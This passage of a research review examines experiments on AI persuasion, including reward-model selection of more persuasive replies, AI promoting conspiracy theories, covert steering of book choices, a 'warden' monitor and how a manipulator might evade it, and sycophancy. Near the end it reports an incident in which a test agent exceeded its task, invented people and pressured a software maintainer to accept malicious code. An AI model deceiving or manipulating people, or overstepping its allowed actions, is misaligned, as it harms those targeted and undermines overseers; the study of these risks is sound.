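Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each question after that, while the human persuaders stayed equally effective throughout. People kept following Claude when it was right but became less willing to follow it when it was wrong, and those who had already resisted one of its wrong answers were especially likely to resist later ones. Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time, which gave people many chances to notice bad advice. An official who uses the same chatbot every day would also have many chances, but she would have far fewer if it misled her only on the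 one decision that mattered to whoever controlled it.

Liu and colleagues also thought Claude might have succeeded partly because it sounded confident, using more words such as "absolutely" and "definitely". The later experiments don't support that as a general explanation, because the AI persuaders that beat the debaters and canvassers used fewer such words than the humans did.

### Paid strangers with little to lose

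The participants in all these contests were volunteers from online panels. Those in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues earned about £12 an hour, which gave them a reason to keep talking. A minister can end a conversation that bores her, and may never start it. AI's lead appeared in 45 of the 49 subgroups that the researchers examined, but officials may still respond differently from the public. The AI also did not face experienced politicians, negotiators or salespeople, who may be harder to beat than debaters and fundraisers.

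The human persuaders were also all strangers to the people they tried to persuade. A minister's chief of staff may have worked with her for ten years, and can remind her of what happened the last time she took similar advice. The AI's advantage over strangers may not hold against someone she already knows and trusts.

Typing may also exaggerate the AI's advantage. The human debaters wrote roughly 34 words a minute, while people speak at around 150. An AI speaking at that rate would need about two minutes to deliver the 294 words it could send as text in under a second. If the AI's advantage comes from how much information it can provide, that advantage should be smaller in a meeting or a phone call. However, the researchers tested only text, and speech differs in other ways that might help either side, such as the rapport people can build.

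Finally, the participants had little to lose by changing their minds. They did not have to live with the policies they endorsed, and the most they could give away was £1. The quiz takers did have a £10 prize as a reason to be accurate, and Claude still misled many of them, but a minister may have her career at stake. Liu and colleagues also forbade the quiz takers to search the web, whereas a minister can ask her staff to check what a chatbot has told her before she acts on it.

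## Experiments on what makes an AI persuasive

The AI persuaders that beat the debaters and canvassers relied on information in their arguments because an earlier, much larger project had found that this worked best. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. They varied the AI's size, training, prompt and the information it had about the participant, and measured how much each change altered its persuasive effect.

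The participants were UK adults, and the design was much like that of the later contests. Participants could leave after two turns and still receive full pay, but they stayed for seven on average. The average persuasive effect was 9.4 points. A 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 3.6 points more.

A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In the follow-up to the contests with human experts, about 15% of AI's effect remained, and at least ten months had passed for half of the participants. The models and policies differed, but the two results suggest that the effect fades over months rather than days.

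### Size, training and prompts

The table shows how much each change to the AI added to its persuasive effect, and how large the effect was without it.

| Change to the AI | Gain (points) | Effect without the change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (companies' own models) | 0.63 | 9.8 |
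| Personalisation | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| A prompt to argue with information | 2.29 | 8.3 |

The first row measures a model's size by how much computation went into its initial training. The gain grows with the logarithm of that amount:

gain = 1.59 × log₁₀(new computation / old computation)

Doubling the computation would add about half a point, and multiplying it by 100 would add 3.2 points. The pattern was clearest among open models, which anyone can download and retrain, because Hackenburg and colleagues had given them all the same further training, or post-training. Size had no reliable effect among the models that companies had post-trained themselves. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two differed only in their post-training. It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5, which is thought to be much larger. The companies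 keep their training methods secret, so the experiments cannot show which part of the new post-training made the difference.

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to make an AI more persuasive. They trained GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the person would change their opinion. Each time a participant sent a message, the persuading AI wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one that the reward model predicted would change their opinion the most.

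This method raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build a highly persuasive AI and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. That is probably true, but such people would also need a reward model like the one in the study, which was a version of GPT-4o trained through OpenAI's service on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. The method helped the companies' models much less, possibly because the candidate replies were too similar for the choice between them to matter.

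Hackenburg and colleagues also trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This added 0.26 points, which they could not distinguish from zero. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, got a different result from similar training. They had 835 people in the United States read short texts on ten subjects, such as statehood for Puerto Rico. The texts came from a small Llama model at three stages of training. They first trained the model on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused to write persuasively. They then trained it on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments for the same claim, so that it would favour the one that had changed people's opinions more.

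Training on persuasive arguments increased the average opinion change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy training alone. The final stage had no detectable further effect. Imitation may have helped here because the model had just learned to write like a conspiracy website, which left plenty of room for improvement. This experiment deserves less weight than the larger one, partly because Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister it. They also found that GPT-4's texts, though personalised and written to persuade, did no better than neutral ones, whereas a single message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points in the larger project.

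Personalisation made little difference, despite the worry about it since the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods. They put the participant's initial rating and reasons into the prompt, trained models on conversations that included nine further details such as age and party, and gave the same information to the reward model. None added more than one point. This fits the corrected result from Salvi's debates, where GPT-4 did not do significantly better with personal facts than without them. But these were facts that a short survey could collect. Someone trying to persuade a particular minister could use her speeches, her voting record and the reasons she gave for past decisions, and no experiment here tested that much detail.

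Each of eight prompts gave the AI a different approach to persuasion. The simplest, which told the AI only to be as persuasive as it could, produced an effect of 8.3 points. Telling the AI to provide facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. Two techniques that human campaigners use did worse than the simplest prompt: moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's experiences before making a case). Both might still work well when people use them, since listeners may not believe that an AI sympathises with them.

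### Counting the claims

To find out why the information prompt worked, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation, a measure they call "information density". GPT-4o did most of the counting, and its counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information prompt and fewer than 10 under the others. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with a persuasive effect 0.30 points larger. We would therefore expect a prompt that led an AI to make 25 claims about an export rule to move opinions by about 3 points more than one that led it to make 15.

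That does not prove that the ten extra claims would cause the 3 points. As in the later contests, the researchers did not randomly assign the number of claims, and prompting the AI for evidence may also make it sound more expert, stay closer to the subject or write more. To isolate the effect of the claims, an experiment would have to vary their number while keeping the length and style of the messages fixed.

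Another reason for caution is that the reward model added 2.32 points to the effect of the open models but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about a third of a point. Most of the gain must have come from something else about the replies it chose, unless the claims it added were far more persuasive than usual. Claim density was the best single predictor that Hackenburg and colleagues found, but it explained only 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions in the experiments.

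### More claims, more errors

Most of what the AI told people was true. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and 81% scored above 50. But the changes that made an AI more persuasive usually made it less accurate. Under the information prompt, the share of accurate claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%. That version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than its predecessor.

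The researchers estimated the effect of an AI that combined the most persuasive model, prompt, training and personalisation. It would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed with it. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30.0% of them inaccurate, or roughly seven inaccurate claims. The average across the experiments was 5.6 claims per conversation, 16.0% of them inaccurate, or about one.

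The evidence suggests that the false claims were not what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. After they controlled for the total number of claims an AI made, the number of false ones had no detectable link with its persuasive effect. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped run the experiments, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model pressed for more and more facts may run out of reliable ones and start producing weaker material. The falsehoods would then be a by-product of making so many claims.

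The test with made-up information was weak, though. The instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, which is too small a change to show much about how lying affects persuasion. A better test would start with a false conclusion and compare an AI that is free to lie with one that is not.

### Arguing people into conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 people in the United States, across four experiments, to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person then talked to an AI that was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

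Standard GPT-4o raised belief in the theory by 11.9 points out of 100 when it argued in favour, and lowered belief by 12.9 points when it argued against. A version with OpenAI's safeguards removed did about the same, because the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where its prompt told it to. Participants also rated the AI's arguments as stronger, and said they had learned more, when it was promoting a theory than when it was debunking one.

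Costello and colleagues then instructed the AI to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguments against the theories remained about as effective as before, but arguments in favour now raised belief by only 4.6 points. In about 15% of the conversations where the AI was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. Even when it did try, it had only 64% of its earlier effect. False claims therefore seem to help a persuader whose conclusion is false. On an ordinary policy question such as rent control, there are usually enough true facts on each side that an AI gains little by making false claims.

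However, AIs that lied more did not always persuade more. In the fourth experiment, 41% of Claude Opus 4.6's claims in support of the theories were false, and it raised belief by 23.2 points. For Gemini 3 Pro, 89% of the claims were false, and it raised belief by 16.1 points. An AI can also mislead people with mostly accurate material. In the most accurate quarter of the conversations in which standard GPT-4o promoted a theory, belief still rose by 11.5 points. The adviser in the dam briefing used the same method, and the minister's staff could check every fact he gave her without finding an error.

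When prompted to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. The other three models in the experiment, from Anthropic, Google and xAI, mostly followed the prompt. A developer can evidently build a model that resists this kind of misuse, but that protects people only from persuaders who use that model.

Corrections worked well. After the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. However, these participants heard the correction immediately, from someone who knew which claims were false, while an official who has been misled would first have to suspect it.

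People who trusted AI more shifted their views further in both directions, while frequent AI users shifted theirs less. More educated people were slightly harder to persuade, and age and politics had no reliable effect. These findings give only a rough idea of how officials would respond, and everyone in the experiments began undecided.

Costello and colleagues also asked people to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and to rate how likely they were to share it. The share of people willing to post in favour of a theory fell by 23.9 percentage points when the AI argued against it. That share rose by 8.8 points when Claude Opus 4.6 argued for a theory, but the rise was not quite statistically significant, even though private belief had risen sharply. People may be more careful about what they say in public because being wrong could damage their reputation.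 If so, an AI might persuade a politician of something that the politician would still hesitate to say publicly.

### Getting people to act

The petition experiments found an even wider gap between opinions and actions. Hackenburg and colleagues had 14,779 UK adults talk to an AI for an average of about seven minutes about causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The AI increased signatures and got people to give 8 pence more of a bonus to the organisation behind the petition. At the end of the survey, people were also 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave a donation with that organisation instead of switching it to another charity.

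The information prompt, which had been the best way to change opinions, gave the AI no advantage in getting people to act. In the first experiment, it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but it increased signatures by almost the same amount as they did. In the second, it came last of eight strategies, with an increase of 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how they would act led to an increase of 21.2 points, and working up from small requests to larger ones led to 20.6. A prompt that let the AI combine all the approaches did best, at 23.7.

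The groups in which people said they had learned a lot from the conversation changed their opinions most, but they were not the groups most likely to sign. Facts may still help when they concern the act itself, such as what a donation would achieve. Hackenburg and colleagues had the AI explain this in the later contest with canvassers.

Even the least effective strategy got about 16 more people in every hundred to sign, so the choice of strategy mattered less than whether the conversation took place. Hackenburg and colleagues think that getting people to talk to the AI may be the main obstacle to persuasion outside a paid survey. That obstacle doesn't exist with a deputy minister who already uses a chatbot to draft her letters. If she was already sympathetic, an AI trying to get her to sign a licence might get further by offering to draft the approval than by giving her more reasons to approve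 it.

### Steering a purchase

An AI adviser can also influence a choice that the user asked for help with. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had 2,012 regular ebook readers each choose a book to receive afterwards from a real catalogue. The researchers secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top. Others described what they wanted to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

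Among people who used the search page, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, about what chance would produce. When the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% chose one. When the chatbot was prompted to persuade people to choose them, 61.2% did. That increase came from what the chatbot said about the books, since listing them first had made little difference.

The chatbot's users seemed about as happy with their books as everyone else, and were no more likely to give them up when offered a dollar. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, so most of those who had wanted to keep it still did. Many people probably had no strong preference among several books they would have enjoyed, which makes this an easy kind of persuasion. A minister's choice between two contractors would matter much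 more, but it might be just as easy to steer if both bids looked sound.

Only 22.3% of the people who met the persuasive chatbot reported any bias, although most of those who did could name a book it had promoted. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, 14.6% reported bias, but the share who chose a sponsored book also fell, to 40.7%. That was still about twice what chance would produce.

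### Labels and warnings

Salvi and colleagues tested whether disclosure makes a chatbot less persuasive. They warned one group that the chatbot would promote certain books and marked those books "Sponsored". In that group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who had no warning, a difference that was not statistically significant. The theory of cheap talk predicts a larger drop, but it applies to claims that nobody can check. Here the readers could look at each book's description, and they may have felt that a sponsored book could suit them just as well.

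Labels that say only that an AI wrote a message do not seem to help much either. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which people read messages about public policies with an AI label, a human label or no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Almost everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far opinions moved or on how accurate people thought the messages were.

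Other experiments have found that labels do matter. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a research survey, describes one in which people found arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI as the author, especially in comparison with a human expert. In another, people thought an adviser less competent once they knew it was an AI, but were just as willing to follow its advice. The results may differ partly because the researchers measured different things. A reader can rate an argument lower because an AI wrote it and still be persuaded by it. A label that names only the author also leaves out whom the AI is working for, which is what an official would most need to know.

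A more promising defence is a second AI that watches the conversation and warns the user. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested one with 120 people. Each person made four decisions with an AI's help: which candidate to hire, which business strategy to present to a board, which fund to invest in, and how much access to their files to give a coding assistant. In two of the four, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate. In half of the experimental conditions, a "warden" read each message and could send the person private advice but could not block anything.

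People made the choice the AI was secretly steering them toward 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% of the time with it. Some people would have made that choice anyway, so 65.4% overstates how many the AI persuaded. The warden worked best for investments, where it cut the AI's success rate by 45 percentage points, and worst for hiring, where the 19-point reduction was not statistically significant. The warden was an older and weaker model than the one it was watching, which matters because an official might one day need protection from an AI more capable than any she could trust to guard her.

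The warden also made people too suspicious of honest advice. When the AI had no hidden goal, the warden made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the choice the AI was properly recommending. In the hiring task, the warden sometimes misclassified an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths as an attempt to steer the decision. Telling the AI about each person's personality and knowledge did not reliably help it manipulate them, but the experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in the larger project.

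In these conversations, the manipulative AI never saw the warden's advice. Someone who wanted to influence a ministry could find out which warden the ministry used and practise against it, much as the coached debaters practised against the AI. They could also avoid false or pushy claims and rely on selected facts, which would give a warden much less to flag.

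## Studies of how officials respond to advice, evidence and AI

Results from paid volunteers are a weaker guide to how ministers would behave if people in power respond differently to the same message. In 2022 the political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected 26 studies in which researchers ran the same randomised experiment on both ordinary people and political elites, such as current or former politicians, civil servants and military officers.

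The studies contained 162 treatments, meaning changes that the researchers made to what some participants read or heard. For each treatment, Kertzer compared its effect on the two groups:

gap = (treated elites − untreated elites) − (treated public − untreated public)

If a message raised support for a policy by 4 points among officials and by 10 among the public, the gap would be 6 points, ignoring the sign. Kertzer found a statistically significant gap for 39 of the 162 treatments. Some of those were probably due to chance, because 162 tests at the usual 5% level should produce about eight false positives even if no real gap exists. After he corrected for this, the gap remained significant for 19 treatments, or 12% of the total.

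Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, reran Kertzer's analysis, which suggests that officials respond much as everyone else does. The result survived many of their checks, but they also noticed that few of the treatments had a significant effect, only 28 on the public and 30 on the elites. If a message moves neither group, the two will look alike even if they differ.

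Among the 28 treatments that moved the public, 43% showed a significant gap after correction, compared with 23% of all the treatments that Guntermann and Lenz kept. They think 28 is too few for a firm conclusion. The 43% may also be too high, because selecting treatments that moved the public favours those whose effects on the public were inflated by chance. Still, AI persuaders do move the public, so these 28 treatments are a better guide to them than the full set, and the results leave open whether officials would respond in the same way. Kertzer's measure also ignores the direction of the gap, so a large gap could mean that officials are either harder or easier to persuade than the public.

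Across the studies, elites and members of the public who had received no treatment held similar opinions, and their answers had a correlation of 0.87. On foreign policy, Kertzer found that the two groups' views matched more closely after he adjusted for demographic differences. People chosen to resemble officials might therefore be better stand-ins for them than the public as a whole.

### Giving mayors evidence

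Some researchers have experimented on serving officials directly. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, worked with an association of Brazilian municipalities, whose mayors are directly elected and have wide powers over local policy. In one experiment, 764 officials, most of them mayors, guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. They then saw the result of a real study and could revise their guess. We can describe how far each official moved with a single number, k:

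new belief = old belief + k × (study's result − old belief)

An official with a k of 0 ignores the study, and one with a k of 1 adopts its result. The average k was about a third, so a mayor who expected a gain of 12 points and read about a study that found 6 would then expect about 10. About a quarter of the officials did not change their expectations at all. On average, the officials showed no tendency to favour results that supported what they already believed.

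The second experiment tested whether evidence changes policy. Hjort and colleagues randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors at a national convention to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. An instructor presented studies showing that such letters get more people to pay, and the mayors took away a printed summary. Interviewers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later to ask whether they were sending reminders.

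Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came, and they may have been keener on raising taxes than the rest, so Hjort and colleagues compared everyone they had invited with everyone they had not. They then scaled up the difference to allow for the invited mayors who stayed away. They estimated that attending raised the chance of using reminders by 10.3 percentage points, from 31.7% in the control group, which implies that the invitation alone raised it by about 4 points. The standard error of the attendance estimate was 5.3 points, which gives a 95% interval from just below zero to about 21, so the true effect could be large or close to nothing.

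More than a year after the session, the mayors' guesses about how well the letters worked were also about a fifth closer to the figure the instructor had given. Tax officials who had not attended also guessed more accurately, perhaps because the mayors had passed on what they learned. Someone who persuades a minister may therefore reach her staff through her, and they may be less likely to question a claim from their boss.

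The mayors were probably easy to persuade because the letters were cheap and uncontroversial, the evidence was good, and they trusted the organisation that hosted the session. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a bare recommendation might have worked as well as the evidence did. Facts seem to have less influence on officials' political opinions. The Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public* reports a study by the political scientist Adam Thal, who found that politicians overestimate how many of their constituents are struggling financially, but that correcting them does not really change their opinions. This may be because a mayor who already wants more tax revenue can use a better way to collect it, while a politician's reasons for favouring or opposing welfare spending may not depend on the exact number of poor constituents.

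Researchers also disagree about how stubborn officials are. *Training Policy Makers in Econometrics* describes an emerging consensus that policymakers are very reluctant to change their beliefs and look for reasons to justify their initial choices. The Brazilian results fit that description only for the quarter of officials who did not change their beliefs.

### How well officials judge evidence

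An official who updates on evidence can still give it the wrong weight. If she reasoned by Bayes' rule, her k would depend on how uncertain she was and how precise the study was:

k = v² / (v² + s²)

Here v² is the variance of her own belief, a measure of her uncertainty, and s² is the variance of the study's result. A larger study has a smaller s², so it should change her belief more. In the Brazilian experiment, one study was 10.9 times as large as another. Under the simplest assumptions, officials should have given it 10.9 times as much weight relative to their prior beliefs, but they gave it only 1.8 times as much. They did notice sample size, and most of those who preferred the larger studies said it was because the results were more precise.

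Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, found a similar weakness among 400 people recruited mainly through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants assigned probabilities to a range of possible effects of a hypothetical programme on school enrolment. They then saw two made-up study results, one of which was two points above or below their average guess. The researchers randomly varied whether the results came with wide margins of error, narrow ones or none.

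People changed their beliefs more in response to good news than bad, and they paid too little attention to the margins of error. Together, these biases could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than a perfect reasoner with the same starting beliefs would, and to be too confident in that estimate. People's 95% ranges were 31% narrower than they should have been. The policymakers in the sample also started out more certain than the researchers, although they knew less about the programmes.

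Only 21% of the participants were policymakers, mostly mid-level officials. Vivalt and Coville argue that such people matter because ministers often lack time to read research and rely on officials' briefings instead. They found no significant differences in bias between policymakers, aid staff and researchers, so a briefing written by experts may contain the same errors the minister would have made herself. However, the Brazilian officials did not give extra weight to good news, so the bias towards good news may depend on the kind of evidence or how researchers present it.

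The source of a recommendation can matter as much as the evidence for it. *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, by Vivalt, Coville and Kc, asked participants (156 policy professionals, according to a World Bank presentation) to choose between programmes whose features varied. Policymakers were willing to accept a programme that raised enrolment by 5.0 percentage points less if a local expert recommended it. A chatbot would have to earn that kind of trust, but a caller who had cloned the local expert's voice could exploit the trust policymakers already had in the expert.

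Nakajima (2021) found that education officials in the United States preferred large studies and studies from places like their own, but did not prefer experiments to observational research. Observational research compares people without randomly assigning them to groups, so researchers can easily mistake a coincidence for an effect. An adviser who selected his facts, as in the dam briefing, could therefore cite the local observational studies that favoured his side and omit the experiments that didn't.

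### Letters written by a language model

In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether a language model could pass for a constituent. They asked students to write letters for and against causes such as gun control, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on the letters, and had it write more. They then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, some written by the students and some by the model, and counted the replies.

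In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, Kreps and Kriner report that legislators replied at nearly the same rate to letters written by a language model and letters written by people, with an overall difference of 2%. The rates were virtually identical on gun control and health, while the model's letters got slightly fewer replies on policing, taxes and reproductive rights. Some of the model's letters contained obvious mistakes, such as one in which "Rebecca Johnson" called herself a single father. Legislators from small districts said they could spot fakes by the name alone, and others noticed that the letters never mentioned anywhere local. A newer model could easily add the name of a local street or school.

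A reply does not show that the letter persuaded anyone. An office may answer every email politely, and an assistant may write the reply instead of the legislator. Kreps and Kriner describe how fake letters could mislead legislators about what voters want, rather than persuade them by argument. Legislators treat letters as a sign of what voters care about, partly because letters take effort to write. A legislator might therefore vote for something she thinks is a bad idea because she believes her district wants it. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments on its internet rules. Only 6% were unique, so the fakes were easy to detect, but a language model can make every comment different.

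The most important gap in the evidence on persuasion is that no published experiment seems to have used a current language model to try to change the minds of serving officials. The experiments with mayors and policymakers used evidence from people, the email study used an obsolete model and measured only replies, and the contests with modern AI all used members of the public. Researchers should be able to fill the gap, since the Brazilian mayors gave up time at a busy convention for a talk about tax letters. But a researcher who tried to shift a minister's view on a live decision would be interfering in government, so the experiment would probably have to use hypothetical policies or ones of little importance.

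### Deferring to machines

Armed forces already take advice from AI when they choose targets, mostly from systems that are not chatbots. The American military's Maven Smart System, for example, combines data from many sources and helps identify possible targets. In the war against Iran, it reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026).

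People may rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy justifies, which is called automation bias, or reject it even when it is more reliable than the alternative, which is called algorithm aversion. In 2003, errors in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and a habit of leaving the system on its automatic settings contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example of algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its answer.

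Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for over-reliance on algorithms and aversion to them among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person tried to identify an aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most.

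The participants were members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this matters little for their task, because junior personnel would normally do it and there is no reason to expect them to differ much from anyone else. That reasoning would not extend to a minister deciding whether to approve a strike. If the pattern does hold for her, a short briefing on AI could make matters worse, because it might take her from wary ignorance to the level of knowledge at which people trust machines too much.

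Kahn and colleagues later ran the same experiment on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets were less prone to automation bias. The researchers suggest that military training helped, since West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and they may have to rely on it in combat, but say they cannot prove this. The cadets took part in May 2025, nearly two years or more after the public did, and people had become much more familiar with AI in the meantime. Fewer than half of the cadets contacted completed the survey, and those who did may have been more conscientious than the rest. None had yet held a command.

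Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors, which come from trusting a machine too much, when the machine is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. This may help explain why people in the quiz experiment learned to resist Claude, whose advice was often wrong.

### An adviser that agrees

A chatbot can mislead an official without trying to change her mind, through sycophancy, which is a language model's tendency to agree with its user and flatter her. Post-training can encourage sycophancy because developers often use people's ratings of replies to decide which behaviour to reinforce, and people may give higher ratings to replies that agree with them.

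Suppose a deputy minister who leans towards an export rule asks a sycophantic chatbot whether it is a good idea. The chatbot says yes and gives six reasons. Her colleague, who leans against the rule, asks the same chatbot and gets six reasons to drop it. Both come away more confident, but each has mostly heard her own opinion repeated with supporting facts.

A sycophantic model is a poor persuader in one sense, because it gives way when its user objects. It would still be useful to someone who wanted the export rule and knew that the deputy minister was almost ready to approve it, because agreement alone might persuade her. The policymakers in Vivalt and Coville's sample were already more certain than the researchers who knew more, so they had little need for an adviser that would increase their certainty.

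How much harm sycophancy does probably depends on who else the official listens to. A deputy minister has a boss, rivals, and civil servants who will tell her when a rule can't be enforced. A president who has dismissed everyone who disagreed with him has fewer people to challenge him, and he might turn to a chatbot because it seems neutral. If it agrees with him too, he may take that as independent confirmation of what his staff have told him. Researchers have mostly studied officials who answer to someone else, so their results may apply least to the leaders for whom sycophancy would matter most.

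### What protects officials and what exposes them

The best protection is that few officials decide alone. A minister's staff can check what a chatbot told her, and another department can argue the opposite case. The theory of rival advisers suggests that this opposition would help even if neither side is neutral. Incentives also seem to matter. Research to Action's *Informing civil servants to make better decisions* (2019) reports that encouraging Ethiopian civil servants to gather evidence before making decisions significantly reduced the errors in their beliefs. This result is promising because the civil servants did not need to be skilled at spotting manipulation.

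Party discipline makes legislators' votes harder to change than their opinions. An AI may convince a legislator that a bill is a mistake, and she may still vote for it because her party tells her to. To change the result, a persuader would have to win over many legislators or the few leaders who decide how the party votes. Party discipline therefore makes those leaders more valuable targets.

Too much information weakens these protections. Prompted by *How Research Affects Policy*, *Do Brazilian mayors use empirical research to make policy choices?* (2021) warned that local politicians could receive more than they can handle as interested parties send them selected evidence. AI makes such evidence much cheaper to produce. A minister who receives ten times as many submissions will probably rely more on summaries, and if her staff use a language model to write them, anyone who influences the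 model can affect what she reads. Her staff would then be checking summaries instead of writing them, and automation bias suggests that they would check less carefully the more reliable the model usually was.

AI can also reduce the number of people involved in a decision. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting operation that had needed more than 2,000. Most of the 2,000 were not there to question the commander's judgement, but some could have noticed a mistake. A ministry that replaced most of its analysts with a chatbot would save money, but it would also lose many of the people who might have told the minister that the chatbot was wrong.

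Officials are therefore probably hardest to manipulate on slow decisions that involve several people, such as a budget or a new law. They are more vulnerable when one person can act quickly on a single source of advice, as a commander may have to when a target is about to move.

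## Manipulation by AI systems in use and in developers' tests

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers told an AI to persuade someone. Outside the laboratory, a propagandist or a campaign manager may give the same instruction. An AI may also persuade or deceive people while doing some other task. That is harder to study, because researchers have to observe it when it happens.

### An agent that put pressure on a stranger

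On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of their research systems. The institute had been testing whether AI agents could solve a hacking puzzle on a simulated network. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, without a person approving each one. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

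In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm, but it warns that several came close and that avoiding harm in those cases depended on somebody being alert.

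Akbulut and colleagues had given their models a covert goal of persuading people, but nobody had told AISI's agent to deceive or persuade anyone. It turned to deception to solve a puzzle. An AI may therefore try to manipulate someone simply because that person is an obstacle to completing a task.

The test conditions made this more likely. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and its instructions did not forbid social engineering. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the puzzle without going beyond the intended task. This is only part of the explanation, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI does not yet know when the agent understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it believed the exercise was fictional. If it thought the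 maintainer was a character in the test, the incident is weaker evidence of how it would treat an official it knew to be real.

Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Claude Mythos 5, which accounted for 43 of the runs, and two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, so they are not 19 independent incidents. The figure of 10 in 122 is also not a rate for ordinary use, because the public cannot get these models in that configuration.

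The maintainer was also well placed to resist, because checking code from strangers was part of his role and the people vouching for this code were strangers too. A civil servant has less reason to be suspicious of a request that seems to come from her own department.

### Persuasion that nobody asked for

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) examined how often models use persuasive techniques when a user merely asks a question. They took 40 popular posts from four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations, and turned each into a question. They simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A language model played the user in 15 different styles, such as arguing, venting or asking for facts. They told the AI to be persuasive in only some of the conversations.

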